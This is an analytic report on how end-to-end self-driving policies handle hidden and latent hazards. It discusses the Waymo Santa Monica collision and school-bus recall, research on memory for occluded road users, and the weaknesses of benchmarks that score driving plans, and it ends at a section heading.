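The safe manoeuvres that the search program found can also serve as training examples. Ma and colleagues trained one copy of LatentDriver further on an equal mix of these examples and recorded driving, and a second copy on recorded driving alone. On new Reactive tests, the copy trained on the mix collided in 23.7% of cases, compared with 78.4% for the copy trained only on recorded driving.

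Part of the improvement came from driving more slowly in general. Slowing the second copy until it covered the same distance as the first produced 57% of the reduction in collisions. The first copy also stopped more often in ordinary traffic, in about 29 of 148 encounters from real recordings, compared with 4 for the second. Following cars often ran into it because cars in a replay can't brake. Most of these collisions disappeared once the simulation let the following cars brake promptly, but on a real road such stops would still be an overreaction.

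The training doesn't show that LatentDriver learned to anticipate. In every example, the network either responded after the road user had come into view or received a version of the scene with see-through obstacles, so no example showed a car slowing for someone it couldn't see. The reported gains also come from Reactive tests, so they are evidence of better reactions.

OnCue leaves out the clues that would make a hidden child predictable. Its scenes contain no ball, and a planner that receives only a list of road users can't detect feet under a van. A camera-based policy could have more information to use. Some of the added pedestrians may also be unrealistic, since the software allows them to run at up to 12.3 m/s, Usain Bolt's top speed, although it is biased toward more typical movement.

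### Do vision-language models recognise latent hazards?

A VLA's pre-training might already have taught it to recognise latent hazards. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and MiniCPM-V-4.6, on 500 still images of roads in Bangladesh. The models had no further training for the task, and the study did not test driving policies.

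For each image, the model had to determine whether there was a hazard, what kind it was, and whether the danger was immediate, latent, both or absent. It also had to choose suitable actions from a list. People had labelled 404 of the images as showing latent hazards, such as a bus blocking the view or a crowd at the roadside.

The models identified the timing correctly in 9.2%, 12.4% and 1.6% of images respectively. Answering "latent" every time would have scored 80.8%, and guessing at random among the four answers would have scored about 25%. Scores this far below chance suggest a consistent bias more than random confusion. MiniCPM never answered "latent", choosing "both" for 283 images and "immediate" for the other 217.

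A model that labels a latent hazard immediate has detected the hazard but overstated its urgency. The models often recommended slowing down or preparing to brake, and their lists of actions shared at least one item with the human list in 67% to 73% of images. They had more trouble choosing specific responses, such as watching the space behind a bus. A driving policy with the same bias might brake too readily for distant risks, but this study can't show how such a policy would drive.

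The labels are also open to dispute. Whether a danger is immediate depends partly on the car's speed, which a still image doesn't show. Four undergraduates each labelled a quarter of the images, and two of them then reviewed the whole set, including their own work. Al Maruf and colleagues therefore have no measure of how often independent labellers would agree. The models are small, and larger ones may do better.

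### Motion as a cue

A still image also can't show which way a ball is rolling or whether a child is walking towards the kerb. A policy that receives several images can in principle infer both. With the 120-degree camera used in the earlier example, a ball crossing the street at 3 m/s, 20 metres ahead, shifts by about 14 pixels in a tenth of a second. That shift is large enough to detect, but in the tests on Alpamayo, small readouts did not reliably distinguish a stopped car from one driving ahead.

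In an amateur test of a Tesla, the car ignored stationary signs and a stationary child dummy but slowed for a moving one. Its policy may rely on motion to determine what to respond to. However, a moving dummy also changes position, so the car may have responded to how close the dummy was to its path. If the stationary dummy was clear of the lane, driving on may have been reasonable. A proper test would put the dummy at the same spot, moving in some runs and stationary in others, and repeat each version many times. Even then, slowing for the moving dummy would only be a reaction to something visible and wouldn't show that the policy can anticipate a hidden hazard.

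A bystander's behaviour can reveal a hazard that the car's sensors miss. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), a Waymo in San Francisco pulled away and killed a cat that had been under the car for several seconds. A woman was crouching beside the car, trying to coax the cat out. Critics argued that a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong. To avoid killing the cat, the car would have needed either a memory of where the cat went or an inference from the woman's posture.

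### The Santa Monica collision

The clearest case of a hidden child on the road is a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The most detailed public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

At about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of an elementary school, then turned left. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the vehicle ahead, a large Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo was doing 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

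*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued to open its own investigation, describes the Suburban as double-parked. The NTSB's later account, based on video, places it in the queue for the stop sign. Either way, there was plenty of warning. NHTSA mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and a line of cars outside a school at that hour is likely to contain children about to get out.

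Waymo presented the outcome as a safety success. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company said its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

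The comparison concerns reaction, because "the same situation" presumably includes the same starting speed. The objection is that a careful driver would already have been going more slowly past a queue of cars at a school. Rough arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Assume that the Waymo and the modelled human brake equally hard and that the human simply starts later. Waymo's figures then give the impact speed $u$ for any starting speed $v$, both in mph:

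$$u_{\text{Waymo}}^2 = v^2 - 253 \qquad u_{\text{human}}^2 = v^2 + 9.4v - 253$$

The 253 is $17^2 - 6^2$, the effect of the Waymo's braking. The term $9.4v$ accounts for the distance lost because the human starts braking later, which is shorter at lower speeds. If the result is zero or negative, the car stops in time.

| Speed before braking | Impact speed, Waymo | Impact speed, modelled human |
|---|---|---|
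| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops | about 11 mph |
| 13 mph | stops | about 6 mph |
| 11 mph | stops | stops |

On these assumptions, an attentive human driving at 13 mph would have hit the girl about as hard as the Waymo did from 17 mph, and the Waymo would have stopped in time from 15 mph. The calculation assumes constant braking and puts the girl in the same place each time. But she had come from the car's left and had already crossed most of its width, so a slightly slower car might have missed her.

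Waymo's claim and the objection can therefore both be correct. The remaining dispute is over how fast the human driver in the comparison should have been going. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, William Riggs, an academic who studies autonomous vehicles, points out that Waymos keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. This is a good argument if the standard is a typical driver, but a weaker one if it is a careful driver.

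The speed limit doesn't settle the matter. The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. At a steady 17 mph, the car would have left the slower zone 1.6 seconds earlier. Newton, in the local news report *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, infers that the car had probably exceeded the limit in that zone. That is plausible, but the car had recently turned at a junction and may still have been accelerating, and the NTSB gives no speed for the 15 mph zone. Newton also reports that the NTSB concluded the car hadn't behaved recklessly, but the NTSB's preliminary report contains no such conclusion.

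NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of children, which is a question about anticipation. According to its page in early September 2026, the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

Neither agency's document explains how Waymo's software set the speed at 17 mph, or how much a learned policy contributed. The speed was well below the 25 mph limit, which could reflect caution about the queue, or the car may not have finished accelerating. Waymo could test this by running the same software through a simulation of the street with the queue and the children removed. If the car still approached at 17 mph, their presence had made no difference to its speed.

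## Does a policy know when a hazard is over?

A policy that has slowed for a ball also has to decide when to speed up again. It can speed up too soon, for example once the ball is out of sight but just before a child runs out after it. It can also keep crawling along an empty street after the hazard has passed.

Resuming early is usually the more dangerous error, but excessive caution invites rear-end collisions and holds up other traffic, including ambulances.

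The event that ends a hazard is often not the end of the trigger:

| Trigger | What ends the hazard | Why a policy might misjudge it |
|---|---|---|
| A ball crosses the road | Enough time passes with no child, or the car passes the spot | The ball is gone long before the danger is |
| A school bus extends its stop arm | The bus retracts the arm and turns off its red lights | Another vehicle may hide the signals |
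| A train reaches a level crossing | The warning lights stop and any barriers rise | A second train may follow the first |
| A fire engine approaches with its siren on | It has passed and no other is coming | A second engine may be out of view |

### What a policy can remember

The simplest form of memory is the set of images in the policy's input, which in Alpamayo's case covers only 0.4 seconds. A longer window takes much more computation, because ten seconds of video from four cameras at the same frame rate would be 400 images per plan instead of 16.

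A policy can instead carry a recurrent state, a set of numbers that the network updates with each new image and passes to the next planning cycle. The compressed record in Tesla's software probably works something like this. A recurrent state can in principle keep information about the ball for as long as necessary, but training determines what it keeps. Keeping that information lowers the training loss only in the few clips where a driver was still going slowly because of a ball.

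The car's own reduced speed is a third, accidental form of memory. If the policy has slowed from 30 to 15 km/h, its ego history still shows the lower speed after the ball has gone, and a policy that tends to repeat its past speed will stay slow for a while. But the right moment to speed up depends on why the car slowed, and the history looks much the same whether it slowed for a ball, a speed bump or a cyclist who has since turned off. The same tendency can keep a car stopped too long, as with the planner that didn't move after its traffic light turned green.

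A VLA could also use its own text as memory if the software included its previous explanation, such as "a ball has crossed, so a child may follow", in the next cycle's input. Alpamayo's inputs, as described earlier, don't include this explanation.

### How quickly the danger fades

An example with invented numbers shows how long a memory would need to be. Suppose a ball has just crossed the road and disappeared. A child is following it with probability $p = 0.3$, and a child who is following appears at a constant average rate of $r = 0.5$ per second. If nobody has appeared after $t$ seconds, the probability that a child is still on the way is

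$$\frac{p\,e^{-rt}}{p\,e^{-rt} + 1 - p}$$

The numerator is the chance that a child is following but has not appeared yet. The denominator adds $1 - p$, the chance that there was never a child.

| Time since the ball disappeared | Probability that a child is still coming |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 30% |
| 0.4 seconds | 26% |
| 1.6 seconds | 16% |
| 4 seconds | 5.5% |
| 7.5 seconds | 1% |
| 10 seconds | 0.3% |

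If a policy sees only the last 1.6 seconds, the ball drops out of its input while the risk is still 16%. With a 0.4-second window, this happens when the risk is 26%. From then on, the policy's images are the same as on a street where there was never a ball, and only the car's reduced speed can still keep it from speeding up.

These percentages suggest that several seconds of memory would be useful here, but a minute would not. They aren't the chance of hitting a child, since the car could stop for many of the children who appear.

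A programmed timer that kept the car slow for, say, four seconds would be a crude substitute, because the right delay depends on the scene. If children appeared half as quickly, the remaining probability that a child will appear would be about 14% after four seconds instead of 5.5%. The car's position matters as well. At 15 km/h, the car passes a gap between parked cars 15 metres ahead in 3.6 seconds, after which a child coming out of that gap can no longer run in front of it.

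The formula also assumes that the policy would see the child. If a delivery van pulls up and blocks the view, the next four seconds provide no evidence that the street is safe, so the probability should stay roughly the same. A policy therefore has to distinguish an empty pavement from one it can't see.

### Remembering road users who are out of view

Common training practice teaches policies to forget hazards that become hidden. Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BeyondSight* that developers usually discard the label for a pedestrian or vehicle whenever no lidar or radar signal reaches it. A network that correctly keeps predicting a pedestrian behind a van then gets no credit, and the standard nuScenes evaluation counts the prediction as a false detection.

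The researchers, from the University of Toronto and Qualcomm, first restored the missing labels in nuScenes. They estimated each hidden road user's position from where it was before it went out of view and, where possible, where it was when it reappeared. This raised the number of labelled positions from 932,000 to 1.33 million, about 30% of which are for hidden road users.

They then modified SparseDrive, an end-to-end policy that represents each road user as a query, a vector containing what the network has inferred about it. BeyondSight updates the queries in three steps:

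$$q^{\text{prior}}_t = D_{\text{prior}}(q_{t-1})$$

$$q^{\text{obs}}_t = D_{\text{obs}}(F_t,\, q^{\text{prior}}_t)$$

$$q^{\text{post}}_t = D_{\text{fusion}}(q^{\text{prior}}_t,\, q^{\text{obs}}_t)$$

The first step moves the previous queries $q_{t-1}$ forward in time without using any images, so the predicted position of a pedestrian walking behind a van keeps moving. The second step compares the result with the current image features $F_t$. The third keeps whichever version of each road user has the higher confidence and refines it. The network also estimates whether each road user is currently visible. The path planner is the same as in SparseDrive, but it receives hidden road users as well as visible ones.

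Papais and colleagues measured detection by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. For hidden road users, SparseDrive scored 0 and BeyondSight scored 0.249, while scores for visible ones hardly changed. Adding the memory but keeping the standard labels left the score at 0, and training the unmodified SparseDrive on the new labels raised it only to 0.021. The two changes together raised it to 0.126, and the rest of the method brought it to 0.249. A recurrent memory can therefore be nearly useless if training doesn't reward the network for remembering.

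The effect on planning is less certain. Papais and colleagues selected 600 heavily occluded samples in which a hidden road user's future path came within 12 metres of the car's plan over four seconds. On these, BeyondSight had an average planning error of 0.56 metres, compared with 0.64 for SparseDrive, and a collision rate of 0.08, compared with 0.163. The paper gives no unit for these two rates, but its other collision rates are percentages, so these probably are too.

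If so, the rates correspond to about one collision and half a collision in 600 plans. The half comes from averaging over plans of one, two and three seconds. One or two scenes could account for the difference. The tests were also open-loop, so they don't show whether the car would have waited for a hidden pedestrian to reappear.

BeyondSight retains queries only for road users it has already detected. It could therefore help if the cameras see a child walk behind a van, but not if the child was there all along. It wouldn't retain a query for the ball either, because balls aren't among the ten object classes it learns to detect.

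Papais and colleagues warn that memory can also cause the opposite error, "false persistence", in which the network continues to represent someone who has gone. After a pedestrian turns round behind the van and goes indoors, the network might still represent them as about to step out. The estimated labels do little to prevent this, because they assume roughly continuous motion and may miss a sudden stop or turn.

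### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus and stay stopped while it displays its signals, so a driver who can see the bus clearly doesn't have to estimate when the hazard is over. Even so, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, sometimes after first slowing or stopping. Waymo's system is not a pure end-to-end policy, so these incidents show that the problem occurs on real roads but not which design caused it.

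The federal investigation began with an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless car that approached the right side of a bus from a side street and stopped. The car then drove around the front, close to students getting off, and down the left side past the extended stop arm.

According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the car couldn't see the flashing lights or stop sign, and that it kept a safe distance from the children. The car plausibly couldn't see the stop sign, because it was facing the right side of the bus and the stop arm is on the left. But failing to see an active signal doesn't show that the signal is off, and children getting off a school bus are a good reason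 to assume it's on.

Cameras on Austin Independent School District (ISD) buses recorded 19 violations involving Waymo vehicles between 19 August and 14 November 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In a letter to Waymo, the district described a car that passed a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The car had apparently treated the hazard as over once the student was out of its path.

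### The fault in the recall filing

Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December. The cars have features that keep them from blocking "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, its software could classify it as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could then drive on to clear the way.

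The features already existed, but according to the filing, they caused this behaviour only after a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo deployed that release broadly in mid-September.

If this account is right, the cars still had the bus in memory, but a wrong prediction gave priority to the wrong one of two conflicting responses. More memory would therefore not have helped. The fault resembles the weakness of modular systems described at the start, since a change to the prediction software caused an older feature to do harm. But an end-to-end policy could learn a similar conflict from recordings of drivers pulling forward to let a bus out.

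The fault probably doesn't explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all from 25 September to 14 November. Austin's 19 recordings begin a month earlier, and Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May, three months before the release. According to the filing, engineers found the fault while investigating "increased rates" of such events, which implies that some had happened before.

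Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transportation for Austin's schools, suggests a different pattern in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. He says that Waymo's cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, and that some don't stop at all. At an ordinary stop sign, a driver stops once and goes when the way is clear, but a school bus's stop arm requires the driver to wait until the bus retracts it. A policy that learned mainly from ordinary stop signs, which are far more common, could easily apply the wrong rule. However, his remark describes how the cars behaved and is not evidence about the software.

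### After the software update

Waymo installed the update on its cars in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025. The update prioritized waiting for a school bus over clearing the way for other vehicles. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo reported no collisions related to the fault. Waymo told Axios it believed the changes had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

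The school district argued that the update had failed, because five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo told it that updates were in place. But all five happened by 14 November, three days before Waymo finished the rollout, so some or all of those cars may still have had the old software.

Later incidents are harder to explain this way. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* quotes a complaint about an incident, apparently on 1 December, in which the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed. By late January 2026, according to Education Week, the district had recorded 23 violations, and its spokesperson said they had continued after the recall.

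Waymo also tested its cars with real buses. According to a school official's account in an Oregon Legislature document, the official supplied seven buses from different manufacturers and Waymo tested two cars with them for four hours, but two or three more violations followed. Passing a test in a parking lot may be weak evidence of how a car will behave on a busy road, where other traffic can hide the signals or seem to require the car to move.

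Human drivers often commit the same violation. Hafezizadeh puts the total for all vehicles in the Austin district at a little over 7,000 a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before its buses had cameras. Waymo's 23 are a tiny share, but a fair comparison would need to account for how many stopped buses Waymos and human drivers each encountered.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a 12 January incident in Austin in which the car behaved correctly at first.

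At about 7:55 a.m., a bus stopped to pick up students on a road with no central divider, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, whose staff advise the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus before an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash.

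The software was uncertain enough to stop the car and request help, but the remote agent's wrong answer ended that correct stop. The NTSB's account doesn't explain the mistake, though the agent might have had a poor view or misread the image. Remote agents, like software, can be wrong about whether a hazard is over, and the November update might not have prevented this mistake.

The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the question. The NTSB's summary gives only the order of events, but the explanation is plausible. When other drivers start to move, the hazard is usually over, as when a traffic light turns green. A policy trained on recordings could learn to rely on that cue and would then fail when the drivers around it moved illegally.

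The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it between early 2027 and early 2028.

### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the recall update in November 2025. NHTSA will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

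Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behaviour around school buses" and had received no citations since March 2026. This is consistent with NHTSA's statement, because most of the incidents could have happened between the update and March. But a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket, and schools are closed for much of the summer, so the lack of citations is only moderate evidence that the cars now stop reliably.

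It is also hard to interpret the statement that most incidents came after the update. The blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that NHTSA's document marks the total as confidential. The period after the update may also be much longer than the period before it, so most incidents could fall there even if the rate per mile had dropped. The later incidents do count against any claim that the update ended the problem. NHTSA now has to determine whether the original fault remained, or whether other faults and wrong answers from remote staff caused the later incidents.

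### Hazards without a clear end

Waymo's cars have also stayed stopped too long. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some of them stalled at dark traffic lights. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises Safety Concerns* reports that staff retrieved at least 63 cars and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. Head Topics is a news aggregator, so these figures need a better source. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* does include a Reuters photograph of a Waymo stopped in the road that day.

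A car that waits for a dark traffic light to turn green will wait until the power returns. Human drivers generally give up on the signal after a few seconds and take turns. To do the same, a policy has to recognise that the hazard won't end in the expected way, which is a different skill from remembering that the hazard exists.

A flooded road also gives no signal that the hazard is over, and here the reported fault was too little caution. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo told NHTSA that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be too deep to cross. Slowing is sensible while the depth is uncertain, but the car should resume only when it has evidence that the water is shallow enough.

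The school-bus update also shows how reducing one error can increase the other. Under the update, a car must stay behind its stopping point even if it is blocking another priority vehicle. That is right when the other vehicle is a city bus running late. But if the same rule applies to ambulances, a Waymo waiting for a school bus could block an ambulance for as long as the children take to board. A human driver might edge aside without passing the bus. To do that, the driver has to treat the two hazards separately instead of choosing between stopping and going.

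## How can evaluators test this behaviour?

To test whether a policy slows for a ball and speeds up again at the right time, an evaluator must control the scene, let the policy drive through it, and repeat the run often enough to rule out luck. None of the common methods fully meets all three requirements.

| Method | Images | Can the tester choose the hazard? | Does the scene respond to the car? | Practical number of runs |
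|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring plans on recorded rare scenes | Real | No | No | Thousands |
| Editing hazards into real images | Real, with edits | Yes | No | Thousands |
| Closed-loop simulation | Synthetic or reconstructed | Yes | Partly | Thousands |
| Track tests with dummies | Real | Yes, within limits | Yes | Tens or hundreds |

### Scoring plans on recorded scenes

Evaluators usually score a plan on a recorded scene by its average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the car's planned positions and the human driver's actual positions. This score misleads because it ignores the direction of the error. Suppose the human slowed from 30 to 15 km/h for a ball. After five seconds, a plan that slows only to 20 km/h ends about 5.6 metres beyond the human's position, and one that slows to 10 km/h ends about 5.6 metres short of it. Both plans get the same ADE, even though the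 first is less cautious than the human and the second is more cautious.

A method can achieve a low error without using camera images. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work that scored well on nuScenes just by extending a car's past motion.

Waymo's Rater Feedback Score, the 10-point score mentioned earlier for its long-tail dataset, compares a plan with several paths that people have rated. It works as follows:

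1. A labeller watches the 20-second recording and picks the critical moment, when the event is visible and the recorded car has just begun to respond.
2. A motion-prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths from that moment. Software narrows them to about a dozen, and the labeller picks three, including at least one good one.
3. Raters start each path at 10 points. They deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficient driving such as hesitation. They can deduct more when several faults occur together.
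4. Software compares the policy's plan with each rated path at three and five seconds. A plan close enough to a rated path gets that path's full score, and the score falls off quickly beyond that distance.
5. The software takes the best match at each of the two times, averages them, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

For a path that the raters scored $s$, the plan receives

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\ 0)}, \qquad m = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

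Here $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the plan's distances from the rated path along the road and across it, and the two $\tau$ values are the tolerances. At 11 m/s or more, the tolerances are 4 metres along the road and 1 metre across it at three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at five seconds. At lower speeds they shrink, to a minimum of half these values. At 30 km/h, the tolerances along the road are about 3.4 metres at three seconds and 6.2 metres at five.

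Suppose the raters scored three paths in the ball scene. They gave 10 to a path that slows to 15 km/h over two seconds, and 6 to one that holds 30 km/h, after deductions for safety and reaction time. The third path is a swerve. A policy that slows to 20 km/h is within tolerance of the best path and scores 10. A policy that ignores the ball matches the second path and scores 6. A policy that brakes steadily to a stop is too far from all three paths, so it gets the minimum of 4. The stop may be an overreaction, but there seems little reason to score it below ignoring the ball.

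The rating process has two further weaknesses for latent hazards. First, raters can step through the recording and see what other road users did next, including whether a child appeared. If none did, they may be reluctant to mark down a path that didn't slow down. Second, the recorded car has already begun to respond at the critical moment, so its ego history may show the human driver starting to brake. A policy that copies the car's recent speed could then get some credit for the human's reaction.

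The rater score is still an improvement on displacement error alone. Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between the two measures across 19 systems submitted to Waymo's leaderboard. One system had among the lowest displacement errors but a much lower rater score than most of the others.

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether either measure identifies unsafe plans. Annotators compared a planned path with the human's path in the same scene and judged whether the plan added any threat that the human's path did not. AI agents then sorted each threat into one of 32 types drawn from California's driver handbook, and people reviewed the results.

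They applied this to three strong planners on 151 scenes from Waymo's validation set. The planner with the lowest displacement error, their own reimplementation of Poutine, added a threat in 65% of scenes. RAP had the highest error but added threats in only 51%. Even among the plans with the highest rater scores, 40% added a threat. In one scene, the human driver yielded to a cyclist but the planner didn't. Its plan still scored a perfect 10, and the top-rated path it matched didn't yield either.

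About half of the 65% comes from a category for poor driving quality, so it isn't a crash rate. Threats of collision appeared in 17% of Poutine's plans and 9% of RAP's, and Sun and colleagues told annotators to count any plausible future risk. The three annotators on the research team agreed with one another fairly well, but the two from outside were less consistent, so other people might get different figures.

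Sun and colleagues argue that their method finds scenes that are hard for every planner, because Poutine also added a threat in 73% of the scenes where RAP did. The two planners' worst tenths of scenes by rater score overlapped by only 25%. But Poutine added a threat in about half of all the scenes, so an overlap of about 53% would occur by chance, compared with 10% for the worst tenths. When Sun and colleagues enlarged the rater-score sets to half the scenes, the overlap was 70%.

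The method suits visible hazards better than the ball. It judges a policy against the human driver's path, so if the human ignored the ball, a policy that also ignores it counts as adding no threat. It also excludes scenes with obvious uncertainty about what would happen next, and that uncertainty is what makes a ball difficult.

### Editing hazards into real images

Evaluators who can't find enough recordings of a hazard can edit it into ordinary ones, as *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did with nuScenes. This lets them test hazards that weren't in the original recordings, such as a collapsed road surface. The Check-Up study described earlier erased real pedestrians, so it could only test hazards that were already there.

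One benchmark has 21 tasks in six groups: sudden emergence, lane blockage, bypass and gap conflicts, signals and rules, intersection conflicts, and road-surface hazards. Each task specifies where the hazard belongs, which region the car must stay out of, and which responses are acceptable. Pairing each task with each of 850 scenes gave 17,850 combinations, and a vision-language model classified 3,446 of them as suitable. An image editor then added the hazards, and 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes passed a quality check.

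The recorded human path may run straight through the new hazard, so it can't serve as the standard. Luo and colleagues instead measure whether the car's planned path, widened to the car's outline, enters the hazard region. For $N$ scenes, the unsafe rate is

$$UR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} ur_i$$

where $ur_i$ is 1 if the path enters the region in scene $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. A second measure, hazard clearance compliance, gives credit for keeping a proper distance:

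$$HCC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-ur_i)\,\min\left(\frac{d_i}{d_{\text{safe}}},\ 1\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the smallest gap between the path and the region, and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the required gap. In an invented example, five scenes each require a gap of 2 metres. The plan enters the region in three scenes, passes 1 metre away in the fourth and 3 metres away in the fifth. The unsafe rate is 3/5, or 60%. The compliance is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1)/5, or 30%.

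All seven planners did badly. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, is the average compliance in scenes where the plan stayed out of the region.

| Planner | Unsafe rate | Clearance compliance | Compliance when outside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 96% |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 93% |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% | 91% |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 70% |
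| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 57% |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 57% |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 62% |

When the hazard appeared, the plans changed by an average of 1.25 to 2.2 metres, depending on the planner. Impromptu VLA's plans changed the most but were not the safest. Some plans moved in the wrong direction or not far enough.

These unsafe rates are hard to interpret without a baseline. The main results don't include how often the plans for the original images crossed the same regions, before there was a hazard to avoid. If that baseline were 95%, an unsafe rate of 80% would mean that the planners avoided some of the hazards. If it were also 80%, the hazards would have made no overall difference.

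Flaws in the edited images add uncertainty. When Luo and colleagues checked 168 approved pairs by hand, 163 passed, which suggests that about 95 of the 3,181 have faults that a person would notice. A network may also respond to faults that people miss. No separate software checked that a hazard visible from two cameras was in the same place in both. A policy could therefore ignore an object because it doesn't look real, or change its plan because of a smudge. Evaluators could test for this by editing a harmless object, such as a ball in a fenced garden, into the same image and measuring how far the plan moves.

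The scoring is also open-loop. The speed and ego history come from a driver who had no hazard to slow for. Those inputs are reasonable for a pedestrian who suddenly steps out, but a driver would have seen a collapsed road from far away and already slowed. Some hazards may also have been too close to avoid at the recorded speed.

Editing would make the 36 versions of the ball scene easy to produce, but evaluators should compare the car's planned speed where a child might appear, not the unsafe rate. Slowing to 15 km/h beside parked vans is a good response to the ball, even though the car still drives through that space. If the space were marked as a region the car must never enter, this plan would count as unsafe, just like one that holds 30 km/h.

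### Letting the policy drive in a simulator

Closed-loop simulation can show what the policy does after its first plan, including whether it speeds up too soon. An evaluator can also keep everything else in the scene the same, as in *Fail2Drive*'s paired routes, or set the exact moment when a pedestrian becomes visible, as OnCue does.

The reliability of a simulated test depends partly on how realistic the simulation looks. Unfamiliar images alone can make a policy drive badly, which may explain many of Alpamayo's early collisions in AlpaSim. For a test involving a ball, the simulator also has to reproduce small details, including how the ball bounces and how few pixels it covers at a distance.

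The behaviour of other road users matters as much. In the simplest simulators, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the policy does, which is why, in OnCue, following cars hit the policy's car when it braked. Simulated drivers that do react can give way too readily. Sun and colleagues describe an "others always yield" bias, in which a planner speeds up when it should give way and still avoids a collision. A policy tested this way could appear safe only because other drivers yielded to it.

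If a simulated test involves a child chasing a ball towards the road, the evaluator also has to choose how the child behaves. If the child always runs out 1.5 seconds after the ball, a policy trained in the same simulator could learn that delay instead of learning to be cautious. The test is harder than most real encounters if the child never notices the car, and too easy if the child always stops at the kerb. The evaluator should vary the delay and the child's reaction, and report the results for each variation.

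Simulator scores can also hide dangerous failures. Sun and colleagues report that leading planners now score near or above human drivers on common simulation benchmarks. They attribute this partly to scoring rules that check only a few kinds of event, such as collisions and red-light violations. A policy that passes a hidden gap at 30 km/h breaks none of those rules unless a child comes out.

Evaluators can best check a simulator by running some of the same scenes on a track. If a car passes parked vans at 18 km/h in the simulator but at 29 km/h on the track, evaluators can't safely rely on the simulator for scenes they haven't run on the track.

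### The school-bus test of Tesla

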